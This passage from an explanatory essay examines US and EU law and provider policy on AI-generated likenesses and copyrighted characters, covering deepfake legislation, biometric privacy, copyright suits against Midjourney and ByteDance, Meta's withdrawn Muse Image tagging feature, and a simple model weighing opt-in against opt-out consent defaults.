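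Sora's "everyone" setting would fit badly with this requirement. If Jake Paul's choice of "everyone" counted as a licence, it would allow anything a stranger types, which would hardly be a specific description of the intended uses. A provider could argue that the setting was a simple authorisation and not a licence, but asking cameo owners which kinds of video they accept would be safer.

The bill also specifies how long protection lasts after death, which OpenAI left vague when it let estates object on behalf of the "recently deceased". The right lasts for ten years after death. The holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, by showing recent authorised public use of the likeness. A film or recording that is still on sale counts as such use.

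If a person died at least ten years before the act became law, the holder of their rights would have to register within 90 days of the act taking effect. Robin Williams's estate could probably register because his films are still on sale, and it could keep renewing until 2084. King's estate could keep renewing until 2038. If Ben's grandfather died twelve years ago and nobody has used his likeness in public since, the family would have no right to register. If he died three years ago, they would have seven years of protection left.

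Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* says people could be liable if they "produce or distribute" an unauthorised replica. The liability clause in the bill's substitute text is narrower. It covers making a replica available to the public, and supplying a product designed or marketed to copy specifically identified people. Someone could apparently generate a video of another person without being liable if they kept it private. OpenAI would have a good defence for offering a general generator, provided it didn't advertise the generator as a way to fake particular celebrities.

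Under the bill, an online service that hosts a replica would generally become liable only after a valid notice or court order, or if it deliberately avoids receiving one. Platforms could then owe up to $750,000 per work, Radio Ink reports. According to Mondaq, a user whose video is removed could file a counter-notice, and the platform would restore the video if nobody sued within 14 days. The bill exempts news, parody and criticism, among other uses. Documentary and biographical uses lose the exemption if they give the false impression that the recording is authentic.

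The bill would therefore give Ben a right to control public replicas, but wouldn't require every provider to copy Sora's cameo system. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that the bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas. A state might then be unable to require consent before a replica is generated.

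### Intimate images

The US Take It Down Act is narrower but already law. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and platforms have had to comply with its removal rules since 19 May 2026. After a valid request from the person shown, or someone acting for them, a covered platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule covers AI-generated images, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Publishing such images can also be a federal crime.

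The removal duty applies to public platforms built mainly around content from their users. Sora might well have qualified, but OpenAI closed it about three weeks before the duty began.

Katie Notopoulos probably couldn't have used this law against the video that made her look pregnant. The law's definition of an intimate image depends on nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so fetish content with clothed people can fall outside it. The law also wouldn't cover an ordinary video of Ben dancing.

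The act also does not give victims a new right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would create one for victims of sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had not voted on it when Paris Hilton campaigned for it at the Capitol, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*. Hilton said a company she works with had found more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her and helped remove more than 60,000.

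The EU has amended its AI Act to ban AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The AI Act regulates those who supply and use AI systems, so the ban can apply to the image generator and not only the website where an image ends up. Like the US act, the ban concerns intimate images and doesn't give people a general right to block harmless videos of themselves.

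### Faces and voices as biometric data

When Ben records a cameo, the company that stores the recording also has to comply with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a photo or recording of an identifiable person as personal data. Stricter rules apply when a company uses software to analyze a face or voice to uniquely identify someone. The company then usually needs the person's explicit consent, unless another exception applies.

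A face template like the one YouTube makes for likeness detection clearly falls under the stricter rules. Sora's identity check probably did too if it compared faces or voices to establish who was in the recording. It is less certain that the rules cover an uploaded photo of Ben, because a model can generate a video of him dancing without identifying him. The company still needs a legal basis for using the photo, but not necessarily explicit consent.

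Under the GDPR, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The regulation does not cover dead people, and it exempts purely personal activities. Ana may therefore have no duties under it when she makes a private clip, but the provider still has them.

The best-known US law of this kind is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry, it must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. The company must delete the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. That may be why YouTube keeps face templates for at most three years, though YouTube has not said so.

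People can sue under the Illinois act without showing that they suffered any harm beyond the violation itself. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims about face scans that companies extracted from photographs. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case about software that suggested whom to tag in photographs.

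It is less clear whether training or running a generator counts as collecting biometric data. Independent musicians suing the AI music generator Udio over copyright also made claims under this act and Illinois's publicity law. In August 2026, a judge sent the case to New York without deciding whether those claims could proceed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Court declines to dismiss independent artists’ copyright class action against Udio*.

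### Why silence is not a copyright licence

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it and distribute copies, among other things. US courts extend this protection to sufficiently distinctive characters. Pikachu's owner therefore keeps these rights even if it says nothing and never fills in OpenAI's form. CODA made much the same point about Japanese law.

In the United States, an exclusive licence must be in writing. Courts can infer a non-exclusive licence from what the owner does, for example when a designer makes a logo for a client and hands it over. They normally won't infer one just because the owner didn't object.

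*Field v. Google* (2006) is the best precedent for an opt-out rule. Blake Field sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. He knew that adding a simple tag would have prevented this and deliberately chose not to, so the court found that he had given Google an implied licence. OpenAI could have tried the same argument against a studio that knew about Sora's opt-out form and ignored it, though the argument would be hopeless against an illustrator who had never heard of the form. But Google's tag was a widely known industry standard and took one line of code, whereas OpenAI gave studios about a week's notice and expected them to list their characters one by one.

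### What fair use could excuse

Permission isn't always necessary. The US doctrine of fair use allows some copying without it. Courts weigh four factors, which would apply to two of Ana's possible videos roughly like this:

| Factor | Pikachu dances at Ben's party | Pikachu leads a strike against his trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Mostly entertainment, which doesn't help Ana much | Comments on the original, which helps her |
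| Nature of the original | Creative, which favours the owner | The same |
| Amount taken | The whole recognisable character | Perhaps no more than the joke needs |
| Effect on the market | Could replace a licensed video | Unlikely to replace one, since few owners license mockery |

Ana's personal use also counts in her favour in both cases. A company that charges for millions of such videos has a weaker argument, so a court could excuse Ana but not the company.

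Because every output is different, studios may have to argue about each alleged infringement separately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. The article also cites lawyer Randall McCarthy's argument that an AI image may be only a draft that the user then changes. This argument is more persuasive for a designer's sketches than for an app like Sora, where users could post the finished video straight to a public feed.

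In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. Anthropic still agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Neither case was about a model that gave users recognisable copies of characters, so a provider could still be liable for what its model produces even if its training was fair use.

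### Hosting a video and making one

If Ana draws Pikachu herself and uploads the cartoon to YouTube, YouTube can rely on a safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects a company from damages for material it stores at a user's direction. The company has to register an agent to receive complaints, remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it, and have a policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts. It loses the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

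Ana gave Sora a sentence, and OpenAI's model generated the video on OpenAI's computers. The safe harbour might have covered storing the finished video in a feed, but generating it is hard to describe as storage. This is a serious weakness in a policy that relies on takedown requests, as OpenAI's did for characters at launch.

OpenAI could have argued that Ana, not OpenAI, made the copy. In 2008, a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about a cable company's remote video recorders, because customers chose what to record. But those customers selected existing programmes, while Ana typed only a few words and the model generated Pikachu's appearance, movements and surroundings.

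A company's software can also discard a rightsholder's complaints. Users of Amazon's printing service upload designs, which Amazon prints on T-shirts when customers order them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Infringement-on-Demand?* (2026) describes how a small clothing company's complaints went to a "virtual trash can" because Amazon's software had classed the sender as a likely fraud. After the company sued, Amazon removed more than 7,500 listings. In October 2026, a judge decided parts of the case and left others for trial. An illustrator who depends on a provider's complaint form could easily have the same trouble.

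Providers gained a stronger defence in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*. Record labels had sued an internet company for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement only if it intends that infringement, either by actively encouraging it or by offering a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to prevent it is not enough. AI image generators have many lawful uses, so rightsholders will mostly have to prove encouragement or show that the provider itself did the copying.

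Lower courts disagree about how broadly *Cox* applies. Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026) discusses a November ruling against the fashion retailer Shein, which suggests that a platform can still be liable if its guidance or promotional features encourage copying. A provider may therefore face more legal risk from a feed that recommends popular SpongeBob videos than from a blank prompt box.

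### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an AI image and video generator, in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued later that year, and the court combined the cases in November. The studios say Midjourney infringed their copyright both by copying their characters for training and by giving subscribers images and videos of those characters (*Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, 2026). Midjourney responds that the law must allow limited use of copyrighted material to create new technologies (Graphic Policy, *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps*, 2025).

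Both sides have spent much of 2026 arguing about evidence. In June, the court refused to make Disney hand over prompts that had not produced the images in its complaint. Those prompts might have helped Midjourney show how often its tool makes something harmless. In August, Judge John Kronstadt questioned limits on what the studios must disclose about their own AI projects. Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026) explains that those projects could bear on licensing markets and fair use. If studios can sell AI companies the right to use their characters, a company that uses those characters without paying does more damage to the market. Disney's agreement with OpenAI suggests that such a market could exist, even though the agreement collapsed before any money changed hands.

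An order of 29 September also requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing.

Midjourney has asked the court to dismiss the claim that it is responsible for its users' infringement, citing *Cox*. The studios replied that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. On 23 November, Judge Kronstadt signalled that he was inclined to let them pursue this claim. He doubted that he could settle a dispute about Midjourney's public image gallery without evidence, according to Clough (2026), in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*. This was not a ruling, and the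 larger question of fair use is still undecided.

The same studios are suing MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. In May 2026, a judge called their claims plausible and refused to dismiss the case (Law360, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v Minimax et al*, 2025). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether MiniMax broke the law.

### ByteDance and Seedance 2.0

The dispute with ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, has so far gone differently. ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and every major Hollywood studio threatened legal action within weeks. On 20 February, the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The examples included SpongeBob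 and a scene from *Stranger Things*. In March, two US senators urged ByteDance to shut the model down.

ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. It covers Seedance and the image model Seedream, which reach users through TikTok, the video editor CapCut and other apps, according to TV Technology's *MPA, ByteDance Reach AI Copyright Protection Deal*. Both sides said newer versions of the models already had better protections. The MPA would not disclose the specific guardrails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood strikes first AI copyright truce with ByteDance* (2026).

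Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ByteDance now blocks characters by default or only those on a list from the studios. In their published statements, the companies mention guardrails but no payment or licence. No court decided whether ByteDance was allowed to train on the studios' films, so the agreement sets no precedent for an illustrator or a publisher outside the MPA.

ByteDance still faces a separate lawsuit from YouTube creators, who say it took millions of their videos to train its video models. A judge has let that case proceed, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

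### How the law treats each control

The table covers the US and EU laws above. Bills that have not passed appear only in the last column.

| Control | What the law demands | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified opt-in | Usually explicit consent in the EU, and a written release in Illinois, before collecting biometric data to identify someone. Permission for copyrighted characters unless an exception applies. | A provider may require opt-in for every face and character, even where the law doesn't. | Whether US publicity law requires consent for non-commercial clips. Whether an "everyone" setting would be specific enough under the NO FAKES Act. |
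| Opt-out form | None of these laws generally requires a provider to offer one for generated likenesses or characters. | A provider may offer one for uses that need no permission, such as much news and satire. | Whether an owner who knew about the form and ignored it has given an implied licence. |
| Removal after publication | Intimate images within 48 hours of a valid US request. Prompt removal of infringing uploads if a host wants the copyright safe harbour. | A host may generally wait for a notice if it doesn't already know of the infringement and meets the other conditions. | Whether the safe harbour covers any part of a service that makes the video itself. Whether Congress will extend removal duties to all realistic replicas. |

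## Should silence count as permission?

Where the law leaves the choice to providers, they have to decide whether an owner's silence counts as permission. Meta, which owns Instagram, treated silence as permission when it released its image model Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Users could type @ and the name of any adult's public Instagram account, and Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, would use photos from that account to put the person in a new picture.

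### Three days of Muse Image

If Ben had a public account and Ana asked for a picture of him as an astronaut, Meta would not have told him. Yet Instagram did notify people when someone reused their posts in ordinary remixes or stickers, according to The Hacker News' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Lets Others Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026). Meta therefore already had a way to tell them.

Ben could opt out with a switch in Instagram's settings. The same switch seems to have controlled ordinary remixes, so someone who enjoyed those had to give them up to block AI pictures. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* warned that opting out didn't remove existing AI pictures.

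Meta defended the feature at first. It said it had automatically excluded private accounts and users under 18, and that adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks", according to International Business Times' *Meta Disables New Muse AI Image Generator After Backlash*. It also told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.

In Public Citizen's *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*, J.B. Branch objected that Meta had buried the opt-out in its settings instead of asking for consent. He wanted Congress to require companies to get people's agreement before using their likenesses in AI products. When Ben let strangers look at his holiday photos, he did not agree to appear in pictures of things he never did, though Meta could reply that people like him had chosen to make their photos public.

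The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA also demanded an opt-in rule. On 10 July, Meta withdrew the feature and admitted in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". International Business Times reported that Meta had disabled Muse Image itself, but the update covered only tagging Instagram accounts. People could still give the model photos, including photos of someone else. Meta does not appear to have restored the tagging feature, and Public Citizen later called it "now-terminated".

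### The case for opt-in

People can't object to something they haven't heard of. *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, from the Identity Theft Resource Center, describes a woman who didn't know Muse Image was using her face until somebody told her. News of the feature spread quickly, and one video on how to opt out got more than 1.5 million views. But Instagram has about three billion monthly users, so even if every view came from a different person, the video reached only about one user in 2,000.

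Notifying everyone, as a supporter of opt-out might suggest, would have helped people with accounts because Instagram can message them, but it would not have helped people who appear in somebody else's photos. If Ana's public account was full of pictures of Ben, his own opt-out setting did not obviously protect him when a stranger tagged her. Meta did not explain in its post how the feature treated other people in an account's photos.

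Objecting also takes effort. The Hacker News lists seven steps for opting out, from opening Instagram to turning off the switch, which is more than "a couple clicks". *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported users' claims that the switch had turned itself back on, though nobody seems to have confirmed them. One switch is a minor nuisance, but if Ben has to find a different one in each of 20 apps and check them all again after every update, most people in his position will give up.

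Opt-in also makes work, since people who are happy to appear must say so in each app. A shared list could reduce the work under either rule. But delay is worse under opt-out, because an unwilling person who puts off the task may appear in pictures they hate, whereas a willing person who delays under opt-in only misses some jokes.

Harm can also come before the objection. Branch told Fortune in 2025 that people remember the first image or video released. He was talking about politics, where a correction may arrive after the vote. Under opt-out, Ben may learn about the rule only because somebody has already used it against him.

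One company's opt-in rule can't prevent all misuse, but that is a weak reason to make misuse easier. Meta could argue that its filters blocked the worst pictures and that opt-in would not have stopped anyone determined to make them. The law firm CMS wrote in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the technology was not particularly novel. Someone who wanted to humiliate Ben could save his photo and upload it to another app. But many people who would never go to that trouble might tag an account on a whim.

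### The case for opt-out

Many people would agree to harmless uses of their faces but never get round to changing a setting. Research on defaults gives this argument some support. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. Of those who had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and of those who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

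The effect also appears when money is at stake. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. In 2001, they reported that 86% of these employees took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change.

People may keep a default setting because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because giving up what they already have feels like a loss. An opt-in rule will therefore probably leave out some people who would be willing to take part.

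But inertia also keeps unwilling people in an opt-out system. In the organ donation experiment, people given no default answered much like those in the opt-out group, which suggests that opt-out came closer to what people wanted. The same may not be true of faces. If Meta had asked its users directly and only 20% had agreed, an opt-out rule would not have reflected what most of them wanted.

An opt-in rule adds little work for friends, since Ana can message Ben before making a birthday picture of him. The rule mainly prevents uses by strangers, which Ben is less likely to welcome.

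The argument from satire is harder to answer. If an app needs a politician's permission before it can depict her, she can block every joke that depicts her by doing nothing. In Reservoir Samples, Joanne Jang of OpenAI counted the loss of uses like these as a real drawback of caution.

A politician who wants to block satire has to do only a little more work under an opt-out default than under an opt-in one. Allegra Spender, an independent member of Australia's parliament, opted out of Muse Image as soon as she heard about it, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). She said she was worried about AI pictures made from people's photos, and there is no sign that she wanted to avoid satire, but a politician who did could have used the same setting. Protecting satire therefore requires an exception that its target can't turn off, whichever default the app uses.

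### A simple model

A small model can show when each default does more damage. Suppose every owner faces one possible use of their likeness or character, and let:

- p be the share of owners who would refuse if asked
- q be the share of those refusers who actually opt out
- r be the share of willing owners who actually opt in
- h be the harm of an unwanted use
- v be the value of a welcome use

An opt-out rule goes wrong when owners who would refuse do nothing. An opt-in rule goes wrong when willing owners do nothing. The average costs per owner are therefore:

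cost of opt-out = p(1 − q)h

cost of opt-in = (1 − p)(1 − r)v

The numbers below are illustrative, since no one has measured them for any of these apps. In this example, only one person in ten acts under either rule, so q = r = 0.1, and v = 1.

| Share who would refuse (p) | Harm (h) | Cost of opt-out | Cost of opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 |
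| 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.80 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 |

If q and r are equal, opt-in leads to smaller losses than opt-out whenever p is greater than v/(v + h). When harm and value are also equal, this means opt-in is better if most owners would refuse, and opt-out is better if most would agree. The last row shows that this majority rule fails when an unwanted use hurts much more than a welcome one pleases. With harm at ten times the value, the threshold is 1/11, so opt-in is better if more than about 9% of owners would refuse.

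For pictures of private people, h is probably several times v. A funny picture of Ben might amuse his friends for a minute, while a cruel one could hurt him for years. Most uses are far less harmful than that, though, and h is an average over all the unwanted ones, including those that only annoy him.

A provider needs to know what share of its users object, but it can't find that by counting opt-outs. If 6% of users opt out, perhaps 60% object and one in ten of them has acted, or perhaps only 6% object and all of them have acted. A survey would help, particularly if it showed people typical pictures before asking.

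Some supporters of opt-in would reject this calculation. CAA said that nobody should use a person's likeness "without clear, documented consent", and it made no exception for when many strangers would enjoy the result. On this view, Ben has the right to withhold his face, and other people's fun can't outweigh his refusal. Someone who believes this will choose opt-in even when p is tiny, while the numbers will matter to someone who thinks Ben's interest is one among several.

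### Adding the public's interest

In the model, a use is bad whenever the owner dislikes it. This assumption can be wrong for satire and criticism. A prime minister may hate a cartoon of himself asleep at a summit, but voters may still benefit from seeing it.

Let s be the public value of a use that its subject would refuse. Opt-out loses this value only when a refuser opts out, but opt-in loses it for every refuser:

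cost of opt-out = p(1 − q)h + pqs

cost of opt-in = (1 − p)(1 − r)v + ps

Setting s to 1 in the first row of the table, where opt-in had the lower total, reverses the result. Opt-out now totals 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, and opt-in totals 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.96.

A third option is to give the subject no veto. The total loss is then ph, because everyone who would refuse is harmed by the use but the public loses nothing. If s is greater than h, this loss is smaller than under opt-out, because when a politician opts out, the public loses more than he gains. Both defaults are therefore wrong for good political satire.

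Many jokes about politicians have little public value, but a provider can't measure that value for each picture, and people disagree about which ones have it. A general rule for satire will protect some worthless cartoons. That still seems better than letting the person being mocked choose which ones are allowed.

### One default does not suit everyone

Opt-in is the better rule for private people like Ben. The public has little interest in pictures of him, he may not hear about an app until someone has used it against him, and friends can ask him for permission. Most pictures of private people are harmless, but Ana gives up very little by messaging him first.

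Politicians should have less control. An app should allow obvious cartoons of them without their permission, for the reasons given in the section on OpenAI's image tools, but let them block photorealistic pictures. This would let politicians block some satire that needs realism. But a realistic fake of a minister taking a bribe can mislead voters even if its maker meant it as a joke, and a cartoon of the same scene makes the point without that risk. Sexual images of politicians have no comparable public value, and a provider should refuse to make them whatever the politician's settings.

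Actors are better placed than Ben to object, because their union and agents can warn them. SAG-AFTRA posted instructions for opting out of Muse Image two days after the launch. Such warnings raise q, which slightly weakens the argument for opt-in. But an actor's face is also part of how she earns a living. In October 2025, SAG-AFTRA said that Sora 2's opt-out rule threatened "the economic foundation of our entire industry", according to TheWrap's *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*. A studio does have less reason to hire an actor if it can use her likeness without paying her, though the union's claim is a large one to make about an app for short clips.

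In a statement in Music Business Worldwide's *Meta scraps AI Muse Image feature that scraped Instagram accounts*, CAA said it wanted artists to set their own terms, restrict and monitor the use of their likenesses, and prevent unauthorised endorsements. CAA has a business interest in this, since it stores clients' likenesses in an archive called AI Vault and could help them sell licences, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. An opt-in rule suits uses that put an actor in a new scene as an unpaid performer. But a caricature that mocks her performance or her politics is closer to ordinary criticism, and her agent should not be able to block it.

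Dead people can't answer, so their silence isn't evidence of what they wanted. An estate can answer for some of them. For the rest, q and r will always be zero, so an opt-in rule blocks even uses that everybody would have welcomed. The harm to relatives is usually greatest soon after a death and fades as the people who knew the person die. That supports the time-limited opt-in rule suggested earlier for Sora, with no permission needed afterwards. Where there is no estate, close relatives should be able to give permission, so that Ben could animate the photo of his grandfather.

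A fictional character's owner is often a company that can read a notice, hire lawyers and negotiate a price. If opting in brings money, the share of willing owners who do so (r) should be fairly high, so an opt-in rule loses fewer welcome uses. An illustrator with one cartoon hedgehog may never hear of the app, and opt-in protects her without requiring her to watch every new product. Copyright law also already requires permission in most cases. Altman's promise of more control for rightsholders was therefore an improvement. Parody still needs an exception, and opt-in will also prevent apps from using old characters whose owners nobody can find.

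### Rules between opt-in and opt-out

A provider can often reduce the harm by helping people to answer, whichever rule it applies to those who don't. Advance notice makes an opt-out rule less harmful because it raises q, the share of refusers who opt out. In the first row of the table, the loss under opt-out was 0.54. If a clear message persuaded 70% of refusers to opt out, the loss would fall to 0.6 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.18, half the loss under opt-in.

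Google tried a similar opt-out in Germany in 2010. Before putting street-level photos of 20 German cities on Street View, it let residents ask for their homes to be blurred. About 244,000 households asked, or just under 3%. This may mean that few people minded, or that many did but never sent a request. Silence after a well-publicised warning is better evidence of agreement than silence without one, but it is still weak.

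Notifying people before each use would protect them more strongly. The app could tell Ben what Ana wants to make and give him a day to object. That would work for an occasional birthday picture but not for a singer with millions of fans, who would get more requests than she could read. It also wouldn't help someone who rarely opens the app, unless the app had to wait for a reply before making the picture, which would make the rule opt-in.

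Meta itself now describes such a system in *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, which covers Meta AI and Vibes, its app for sharing AI videos. As of November 2026, users take a photo of themselves in the app and choose one of four audiences, from "only me" to "everyone", much as they did in Sora. Ana can then add Ben to a picture by typing @ and his username, but only if his settings allow it. Otherwise, she can send him a request.

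Ben gets a notification when someone posts a video with him in it, and he can view and delete both public videos and unpublished drafts. Blocking or unfollowing Ana stops her from making new ones, but old ones stay until he deletes them. This is far more control than Muse Image's tagging feature gave him, and friends can still make pictures of each other.

A request takes Ana a few seconds and raises r. In the second row of the table, opt-in cost 0.72 and opt-out 0.18. If requests raised r to 0.8, opt-in would cost only 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16, slightly less than opt-out. But requests can become a nuisance, and Ben may find it awkward to refuse a friend. If he doesn't have the app, Meta invites him to download it, and he has to give Meta a photo of his face before he can say yes. He can refuse by ignoring the request.

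Meta could also have asked everyone on Instagram. The next time Ben opened the app, he could have seen a screen asking whether other people could use his public photos in AI pictures, with "yes" and "no" equally easy to choose. Until he answered, the app would have treated his silence as a no. People would have found the screen annoying, and some would have tapped anything to get rid of it, but the answers would still have given Meta far better evidence of what they wanted than a switch that most users never saw.

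An app could also vary the default by type of content. It might allow cartoon versions of people without asking, require permission for realistic ones, and ban sexual ones made without consent. This would leave room for caricature while protecting people from convincing fakes. But Ben may dislike a cartoon too, and a filter can miss an insult that is obvious to everyone who knows him. For private people, the app should therefore apply these limits in addition to requiring permission. For politicians, the limits can provide much of the protection, and cartoons of them would not need their approval.
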